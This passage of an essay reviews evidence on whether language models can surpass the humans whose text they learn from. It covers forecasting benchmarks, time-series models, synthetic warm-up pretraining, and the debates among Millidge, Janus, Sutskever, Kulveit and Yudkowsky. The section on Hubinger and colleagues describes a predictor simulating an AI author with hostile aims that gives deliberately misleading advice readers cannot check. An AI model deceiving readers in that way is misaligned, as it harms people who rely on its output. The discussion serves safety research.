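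Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models two ideas for an AI method and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea from after the model's cutoff. GPT-4.1 was right 52 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, and with a search tool limited to earlier papers, it reached 77 percent. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, the tuned system scored 64 percent and the majority vote of five researchers scored 49 percent. With so few pairs, the size of that lead is uncertain. The system also scored 63.6 percent on a small set of ideas with unpublished results.

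Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked how large each effect would be. The models had no web access, and the results became public only after the models' cutoffs. Vivalt also asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the papers used, but flagged some in papers already excluded because of earlier disclosures.

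The newest model in that study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The table gives the mean squared error, scaled by how much each outcome varies between people.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1, an older model | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

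Part of the remaining error comes from the studies themselves, because an experiment on a limited number of people measures an effect with random error that no forecaster can anticipate. On the questions where Vivalt could estimate and subtract this noise, Astra's error was 0.0145. The models' 80 percent ranges contained the true result about as often as they should, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. This is much closer to what the log-loss optimum would produce than the flat self-ratings in *SciPredict* are. However, the models were compared with simple rules, so the results don't show whether they outdid economists.

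*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions for survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and a similarly high correlation for unpublished studies. GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters. Correlations were low for field experiments, where people act in their ordinary surroundings instead of answering questions. Predicting what people write in reply to a question is closer to a language model's training than predicting what they do.

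### Unpublished laboratory work

The strongest safeguard is to ask about experiments with unreleased results. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 16 tasks built from unpublished laboratory work on antibodies, chemical reactions and battery electrolytes, and 100 built from recent papers. Each task gives the model several versions of an experiment, such as the same reaction with different additives, to rank by measured outcome. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

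They tested twelve recent models in thirteen configurations. Each could search the web, run simulations and work for up to eight hours. On the published tasks, Astra scored 0.43 at its medium effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.48, but its safety filter blocked more than half the tasks. On the unpublished tasks, all but one configuration did significantly better than random. Among those with at least nine scored tasks, average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41.

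Performance depended heavily on the quantity measured. Every configuration scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking a similar set by the range of voltages they withstand. At its maximum effort setting, Astra typically worked almost five times as long but scored no higher.

Because the tasks were unpublished, the systems could not have memorised the answers. The results still don't isolate what pretraining contributed, because the systems also had extensive later training and could look up related research during the task.

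### News and prediction markets

Questions about events that haven't happened yet provide the same protection, as Epoch AI points out about ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison extrapolates from forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises this baseline as frozen.

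A live contest had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The forecasters receive that price along with the question. Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters with enough settled questions and found that 442 did worse than the price they had received. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. A market price combines many people's judgements, so these systems have matched skilled individuals without clearly improving on a crowd. They also search current news, which a model predicting web text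 during pretraining can't do.

### Columns of numbers

Instrument readings often appear as a plain series of numbers, which a language model can continue like any other text. The usual test, also used in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025), puts the first 80 percent of a series in the prompt and scores the model's forecast of the rest. The forecast is called zero-shot if the model was not trained on that series. Many test series have been public for years, so a model may have memorized how they end. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that even GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, offers no general guarantee that its test series are absent from a model's training data.

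Another objection is that the text training may contribute nothing. Many forecasting systems attach a language model to components that process numbers directly, then train the combined system on time series. The same survey describes an experiment in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it, and a larger experiment in which including the language model helped. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by starting the same network from either text-trained or random weights. The text-trained weights led to lower error on all 17 tests in one design and on 12 of 17 in another.

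*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) found that a language model fine-tuned on time series reuses directions in its internal representation that it had learned from text. The model might have learned these directions from tables and logs in the training data, or from repetition in ordinary prose. To find out, someone would have to pretrain one model with the numerical text and one without it, then compare their forecasts.

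Models built to forecast time series do better. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) cites a GIFT-Eval comparison in which three models pretrained on large collections of series each had lower zero-shot error than every statistical or neural baseline listed. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a model trained on both text and time series, with about 8 percent of its training computation spent on series. The model forecast more accurately than repeating the last season's values would, but less accurately than the dedicated models. Further training on text and series mixed together raised its forecasting error from 0.690 to 0.754 but improved its results on tasks that combine the two.

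The dedicated models can also use inputs that web pages rarely contain. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, starts from the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, whereas a typical weather page gives a few readings from one town. A language model could not recover the missing measurements from that page, however well it learned to predict the text.

The evidence on web tables is more limited. In the extractor experiment described earlier, models answered more questions about Wikipedia tables after training on pages with intact tables. Those questions test whether a model can find and use values in a table, not whether it can predict a value that nobody has measured.

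### Pooled knowledge or unstated regularities

A model that predicts results better than specialists may have combined more published knowledge than one person can read, or it may have learned a regularity that no one had stated. Defenders of the imitation ceiling already accept that combining knowledge gives a model breadth. But if nobody knew the regularity, the model would have learned an ability from the world, through results that people had only recorded.

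The line between using published facts and discovering something new is blurry. Suppose 500 papers each report how one drug affects one type of cell, and nobody has compared the results. A model that predicted the next result from a pattern across all 500 would be using only published facts, but the pattern would be new. A statistician with enough time could find the same pattern, so even this wouldn't clearly exceed what people can do with computers.

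BrainBench results are weak evidence against the simplest kind of pooling, in which models just contain more of what experts know. If that were so, the same questions should be easy for both. But the correlation in question difficulty was only 0.15 between models and people, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Cues in the wording of the abstracts or noise in the human answers could also produce this pattern.

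The fine-tuning experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest to showing that a model can learn a regularity from outcomes alone. The 6,000 training examples showed which idea had won but not why, and training on them raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on later pairs by 25 points. Training on explanations the model had written itself did not improve accuracy. The older GPT-3.5 gained only about 9 points from the same data and ended at 54 percent. Much of the skill therefore probably depended on what GPT-4.1 had already read, and the outcomes may have taught it which parts of that knowledge to use.

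The models' laboratory rankings look more like shared human expectations. Tu and colleagues found that these rankings correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.52, than with the measurements, at 0.33. When experiments differed in a variable such as temperature or concentration, a quarter of the models' rankings rose or fell steadily with that variable, compared with 11 percent of the measured rankings. Textbooks commonly assume that increasing one quantity increases another, and the models applied this assumption too often.

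These studies can largely rule out memorised answers, especially where the results were unpublished. They can't distinguish pooling from discovery, because every model was trained on both the measurements and people's interpretations of them. A better test would train one model on methods and measured values, with discussions and review articles removed, and another on the discussions, with the values removed. If the first model predicted new results better than both the second and specialists given time to read, the skill would probably come from the measurements themselves.

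Models trained only on text from before an early cutoff date allow another test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including Ranke-4B, a set of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could give such a model the measurements available at its cutoff and ask it to predict results that scientists explained only later. Success would be strong evidence that the model had found a regularity nobody had stated. A failure would be less informative, because Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and learned from 80 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models train on.

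## Whether the skill transfers to other tasks and shows in the model's writing

Few people want a language model to predict server logs or the last row of a simulation. Users will notice the skills a model learns from such text only if those skills carry over to other tasks and appear in what the model writes, not just in the probabilities it assigns.

### Warming up on brackets and automata

Most experiments on transfer add a short warm-up before ordinary pretraining. A network first learns to predict sequences generated by a simple program, then trains on text, and the researchers compare it with one trained only on text. Between the two stages, they usually give the network a new vocabulary with random starting values, so any advantage must come from its inner layers.

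In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate GPT-2 networks, each on the output of a single elementary cellular automaton. To test transfer more strictly, they then froze the inner layers, so that only new input and output layers could learn the later tasks of solving pattern puzzles and predicting moves in games between strong chess players. Networks trained on rules with complex behaviour generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted the moves more accurately than networks trained on uniform or repetitive rules. Networks trained on some chaotic rules did badly, which fits the failure of other networks to learn anything from many steps of Rule 30.

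Zhang and colleagues' results fall far short of establishing their conjecture that exposure to complexity may be enough to create intelligence. Nearly all the networks eventually solved the puzzles, so the puzzle scores measure how fast they learned. The chess task was to predict moves that people had played.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, let every layer keep learning and used artificial languages made of brackets. In the most useful language, every opening bracket must eventually close, but pairs of different types can cross, as in `([)]`. A 1-billion-parameter model first trained on about 30 million tokens of this language needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 1.63 billion, or 33 percent fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of web text.

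The controls make this result more convincing. Warming up on random strings raised the final loss, and in smaller models the brackets worked better than an equally long warm-up on more web text. Sequences that matched the brackets' short-range statistics but broke the rule helped less than the brackets did. Warming up for too long was harmful.

In *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), small models first trained on 2 to 10 million tokens generated by simple programs, such as ones that sort a list or remove duplicates. They then reached the same loss with 55 percent of the usual amount of web text, 67 percent of the usual amount of code or 86 percent of the usual amount of mathematics problems. Different programs improved different skills. Training on sequences of brackets raised a tiny network's accuracy at finding one item in a long list from about 10 to 98 percent,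 while training on sequences from an automaton helped with adding numbers written backwards. Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used more varied data. Each sequence came from a 12-by-12 grid whose update rule was a small neural network with random weights. The rule changed with each sequence, so the model had to work it out from the opening grids. Models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on 164 million tokens of this data before ordinary pretraining, and they finished with perplexity about 4 to 6 percent lower than models that skipped this step. The effect on reasoning was modest. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

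### Whether the advantage lasts

A simpler change can produce the same gain. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the automaton experiments and found a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity. When they drew the random starting values for the vocabulary from a narrower range, the model without a warm-up improved by 9 percent, and the warm-up no longer made a difference.

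They also fixed the total amount of computation, so using some on brackets or automata left less for text. Under this limit, the warm-up never lowered the final loss on text, even when the only alternative was to repeat the same 100 million tokens. When they added the warm-up to the full amount of text training, it helped models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. By 1 billion tokens, it no longer had an advantage over the best starting values.

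Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, and trained some of the 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. A bracket warm-up raised the average score on ten benchmarks by about 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 at 7 billion. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text had almost no effect. In one comparison, the warmed-up model scored slightly higher after 63 billion tokens than the ordinary one after 84 billion.

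Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Yamaguchi and colleagues report benchmark scores and do not claim a lower loss on text. Stern and colleagues say the Yamaguchi team also used only one scheme for the starting values, so better starting values might shrink that team's gains too. The Yamaguchi team ran most of its configurations only once, which is weak evidence for differences of about a point.

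| Study | Warm-up | Largest model | Result compared with no warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Crossing brackets | 1 billion parameters | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Lee and colleagues | Random automata | 3 billion | Perplexity about 6% lower |
| Stern and colleagues | Brackets or automata | 881 million | No gain with equal computation |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Crossing brackets | 7 billion | 0.6 points higher on benchmarks |

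The studies also disagree on details. Jiang and colleagues found removing duplicates to be among the best warm-up tasks, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points. Stern and colleagues found that models forget the program's patterns once text training begins, and suggest mixing the two kinds of data throughout. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) found mixing far less effective than a separate early phase. When that phase used 1 percent of the tokens, their small models gained up to 3.9 points on questions that require combining several facts, although perplexity hardly changed. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) instead found a lower loss without consistent gains on linguistic tests. They also found training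 on extra text more efficient than training on music, grammars or automata.

### What carries over

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of one such advantage in *What Survives the Reset*. They warmed models up on several kinds of data, including brackets and English, and replaced the vocabulary before the main training. English gave by far the largest early lead, most of which came from an induction circuit, a few connected parts of the network that continue repeated patterns. After reading "a b c", the circuit predicts "c" the next time "b" appears. One part labels each token with the token before it, and a later part finds the token labelled "b", which is "c", and copies it.

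The team then built this circuit by hand in a network with otherwise random weights. After 30 million words of training, that network had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the network with the full English warm-up and 88.4 for one with no head start. The whole advantage at that point therefore came from a general copying routine. Networks that start from scratch form the same circuit after roughly 15 to 30 million words, a tiny part of a normal training run, and the lead then shrinks.

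The brackets, by contrast, did not produce an induction circuit. Their advantage was smaller but lasted longer, and by 300 million words it had overtaken that of English. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that brackets train a model to find one particular earlier item in a long text, since the models improved more reliably at this than at grammar. Oddly, a language of repeated strings, which should teach copying directly, did harm when Hu and colleagues tried it.

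How far this kind of learning can go without any text is the subject of *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026). One network wrote short programs, and a second learned to predict their output. The first earned a reward for programs whose output pushed the second further in the direction it had recently been learning. Neither trained on natural data, although the team used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The second network's loss on text, images, music and speech fell predictably as the computation $C$ grew, following

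$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each kind of data. Programs drawn at random from a fixed distribution gave much slower progress.

Cowsik and colleagues attribute the transfer to regularities such as copying and nesting, which occur in almost any data. A network that learns them can lower its loss on English without knowing any English, but it can't learn facts such as the capital of Peru from them. The floor $E$ for a network trained this way should therefore be well above the irreducible loss of the text.

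### Code and pictures

Developers have long believed that code improves reasoning in general. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that support this. Ma and colleagues (2024) found that mixing code with text improved logical, scientific and legal reasoning, and Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) got the best overall results when about a quarter of the data was code.

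Zhao and colleagues then ran a larger test with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. They separated standalone programs, with the comments removed, from pages that mix code with explanations. They replaced only the standalone programs with more of everything else and trained again. The model trained on the programs was much better at programming, but its overall results on mathematics were 14.38 percent lower than the other model's. The loss was largest on competition-level problems and small on school-level ones. They conclude that the earlier benefits probably came from worked explanations that happen to contain code.

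Humans wrote nearly all of this code, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about machine output. Its most relevant lesson is that, with a fixed number of tokens, adding one kind of text means removing another, so the model can gain a real skill from the first and lose a different one. A direct test would remove only the logs, tables and printed results from a large corpus and leave the source code in.

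Finzi and colleagues say that pretraining on text transfers more broadly than pretraining on images, and explain this by text's higher epiplexity, or learnable structure. Light and objects determine most of what a photograph contains, so the comparison suggests that a non-human generator isn't enough to make data teach general skills. They add that epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task, since a model can learn a great deal of structure that is useless elsewhere.

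The transfer experiments found lower loss on text, quicker learning, better recall, and a few more correct answers to questions that people can answer, but no ability above human level. A warm-up might still help a model reach some superhuman ability sooner, but no one has shown this.

### Why a better predictor may write no better answers

The transfer experiments mostly score predictions. In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge described a further obstacle to carrying abilities over from prediction to writing when the abilities exceed those of human authors.

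As pretraining scales up, a model matches the true probabilities of web text more closely. Suppose a pretrained model has worked out how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend, which is called alignment, and someone gives it the opening "The solution to alignment is:". The answer isn't on the web, but many statements that the problem is unsolved are, along with some confident mistakes, so a good predictor continues the prompt with one of these.

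Log loss penalises a model for predicting a correct solution that no page gives. If the model put 10 percent of its probability on such a solution, its loss would rise by about 0.1 nats on each page with this opening. Millidge suggests that a mid-sized model might generalise beyond its data for a while and then stop as its predictions improved, much as children say "goed" before they learn "went".

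A more elaborate prompt has the same problem. Someone could write that the year is 2050 and the text below is a textbook on how researchers solved alignment. On today's web, text like that comes from people discussing prompts or from eccentric forums, so an accurate predictor continues it the way those sources would. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, since it favours the answer that is already most common.

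According to Millidge, prompting can steer the model towards some part of the existing data, or it can generate varied guesses from which a person picks the good ones. Both require information from outside the model. If the right answer has a probability of $2^{-k}$, a prompt that makes it nearly certain has to supply about $k$ bits, and picking it out of random samples takes about $2^k$ attempts. For an answer with a one in a million chance, that is about 20 bits or a million attempts. Millidge thinks models may already contain some undiscovered results, but that someone might have to almost derive a result before they could write a prompt specific enough to extract it.

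Training a model to follow instructions doesn't remove the difficulty. The training data pairs many questions with answers, so the model learns to predict what the writer of those answers would say. That writer doesn't know how to solve alignment either, and would probably reply that the problem is hard and unsolved.

Millidge argues that learning more facts improves a model's predictions at first, but that later improvements come increasingly from modelling exactly how people are wrong. The data may also be insufficient to determine the truth, because many accounts of human psychology could fit the same web pages, and a model that only reads cannot run an experiment to choose between them.

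Millidge accepts that predicting text could produce superintelligence if the data were full of superintelligent behaviour. But by assumption, nobody yet has a system that can produce such data. Distillation doesn't solve this bootstrapping problem, because the first model in the chain would still have to become superintelligent without that data.

### What the whole dataset implies

The pseudonymous writer Janus made the best-known case for the opposite view in a 2022 essay, "Simulators". Janus held that the limit on what a model can learn from a dataset is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by" all of its texts together, rather than the ability of its most capable author. Just as an accurate model of physics can simulate arrangements of matter that nobody has observed, a model that had learned the rules behind people's writing could simulate writers and situations that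 never existed.

Ilya Sutskever turned this idea into a practical proposal in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked whether next-token prediction could surpass people, he suggested asking a sufficiently good model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person need not exist, he argued, because the model could extrapolate from what it has learned from ordinary people about how traits like insight affect behaviour. When Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, Sutskever answered that predicting ordinary people well already requires understanding the thoughts and circumstances that produced their words.

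Millidge expects a network to interpret an unfamiliar prompt as coming from some familiar source, whereas Sutskever expects it to extend a trend. Measuring log loss can't show who is right, because a prompt that never occurs in the data has no true probabilities for the network to match. Two networks could predict the web equally well and still continue such a prompt in quite different ways.

Chess would allow a fair test. Researchers could train a model on games between players rated 1500 or below, with the ratings in the headers, and then prompt it with a header that rates both players 2500. This test wouldn't work on the *Transcendence* models because their training games had no ratings. A model that had learned how blunders become rarer as ratings rise might well play above 1500. It seems much less likely to find moves that no human at any level has considered, because nothing in the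 data would point towards them.

A critic of Sutskever's answer called the human level a soft cap, arguing that language is efficient to learn from because it is a compressed record of what people have already found out. Going further requires new observations of the world, and a model learns much less from each one. The weaker transfer from images fits this view.

The 2050 textbook and the wise stranger are unnecessary when the data already contains a superhuman source. Nardo's Stockfish prompt avoids the problem because the likely move in records of engine games is also the strong move, so the model can write the best moves it can predict. In a table of squares, the likely entry is likewise the correct one.

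After a description of an experiment, the most accurate continuation is the result the experiment would produce, subject to scientists' habits in choosing what to publish. The model doesn't have to simulate a superhuman scientist to predict that result. If it has learned to predict melting points better than chemists can, it will show this when given the start of a table of melting points, but it may not when asked for an opinion about them, because in that context it has learned to predict people's opinions.

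### When the likeliest author is an AI

A prompt can also succeed in calling for superhuman text and still go wrong. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They asked whom a good predictor would take to be the author of a text that no person could have written. The odds follow from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{person} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{person})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{person})}$$

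Suppose the model estimates that one in 100 textbooks from 2050 will have an AI author, and that an AI is 10,000 times as likely as a person to write one this good. The odds that an AI wrote this one are then about 101 to 1, so the model will continue the text as it predicts such an AI would. If it predicts that the AI has hostile aims, an accurate continuation might include deliberately misleading advice on a subject that readers can't check.

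Hubinger and colleagues therefore preferred prompts for work that skilled people could plausibly have produced, in circumstances where a powerful AI is unlikely to be the author. This makes the output safer to use, but it gives up much of the model's ability to do better than human authors.

The argument needs some updating because AI writing is now common on the web. In 2023 a model's training data contained little of it, so its representation of an AI author would have been based largely on fiction and forecasts. Now a prompt that suggests an AI author may lead a model to produce the style and errors of an ordinary chatbot. In mathematics, however, published AI proofs give a model real examples to continue.

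### How much difficulty tells us

The discussion of hidden ability assumes that the network has such ability. Yudkowsky encouraged that assumption in his essay by stressing how hard it is to predict the web. Jan Kulveit agreed with his conclusion that the task does not cap a model at human level, but thought the argument from difficulty was mistaken.

Kulveit pointed out that human brains also work partly by predicting, in their case what the senses will detect next. Without a limit on resources, that task is as hard as predicting the web. Physicists who found the Higgs particle had to predict the combined readings of enormous detectors. Although people's task is also unlimited, its difficulty is little evidence of how capable any given person is. Trying to predict lottery numbers, for example, doesn't make someone able to predict them.

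A learner with limited resources acquires the skills that most improve its performance. Predicting a person's random slips exactly would take too many resources, so an efficient network gives them a rough probability. For systematic mistakes, the most efficient method may be to reproduce the thinking that led to them. A network with limited resources could therefore end up reasoning like a person in some places and very differently in others. Kulveit added that comparing the difficulty of tasks makes sense only at a stated level of performance. GPT-4 predicts web text better than a person can, but a person makes better use of a stream of visual input, so neither task is simply harder.

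Yudkowsky replied that in the essay he was arguing only against the claim that a system trained to imitate human text can't learn abilities that people lack. He did not argue that a model's task is harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve. Kulveit agreed that the claim about imitation is wrong, but still thought that Yudkowsky had defended the right answer badly and should have compared the two kinds of mind and their limits.

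The networks that learned nothing from 48 steps of Rule 30 are evidence for Kulveit's view on this point, since that task has a perfect solution. A prompt can't bring out an ability that training never produced. Yudkowsky's narrower claim is consistent with this result, because he claims only that imitation doesn't impose a ceiling on ability and doesn't predict how capable a real network will become.

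### What reinforcement learning can reach

If a network has an ability it doesn't use, later reinforcement learning can bring it out by making successful attempts more likely. This training supplies the information that Millidge says a prompt would have to contain.

In the earlier example of a mixed chess corpus, a model may choose the common human mistake more often than the engine's move, even after learning to predict the engine's move. In that case, reinforcement learning that rewards wins only has to make the model choose the engine's move more often, which should take much less training than learning the chess from nothing.

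The model must succeed occasionally for this to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability $P$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-P)^n$$

If a model's success rate on a task is one in 1,000, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. If the rate is one in a billion, that chance is about one in a million, and the model almost never receives a reward to learn from. Pretraining therefore matters for reinforcement learning even when its benefits look small. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a small code model solved none of a set of programming problems in 80 attempts each, while the same model with a procedural warm-up solved some. Reinforcement learning could start from the warmed-up model, whereas the original would have had no correct solutions to reward.

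It is hard to tell in finished systems which abilities came from pretraining and which from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a small chess version of the whole process, with stages for predicting human games, written reasoning, and reinforcement learning on puzzles. Replacing some of the human games with engine games, while keeping the later stages the same, would show whether pretraining on machine text lets reinforcement learning improve the model more.

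Reinforcement learning also solves part of the bootstrapping problem, because successful attempts become new data that no person wrote. Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, argues that the method already yields data that is better than human data. So far, developers have improved their data largely by drawing on expert knowledge and human-built software. Beyond human level, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

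Millidge argues that rewards can improve a model only at tasks where its answers can be checked. A program can check a proof or the result of a chess game almost at once, so models can practise these tasks millions of times. Checking a new drug or a theory of the climate requires an experiment, which may take months. In these fields, published measurements are one of the few large sources of answers to practise on.
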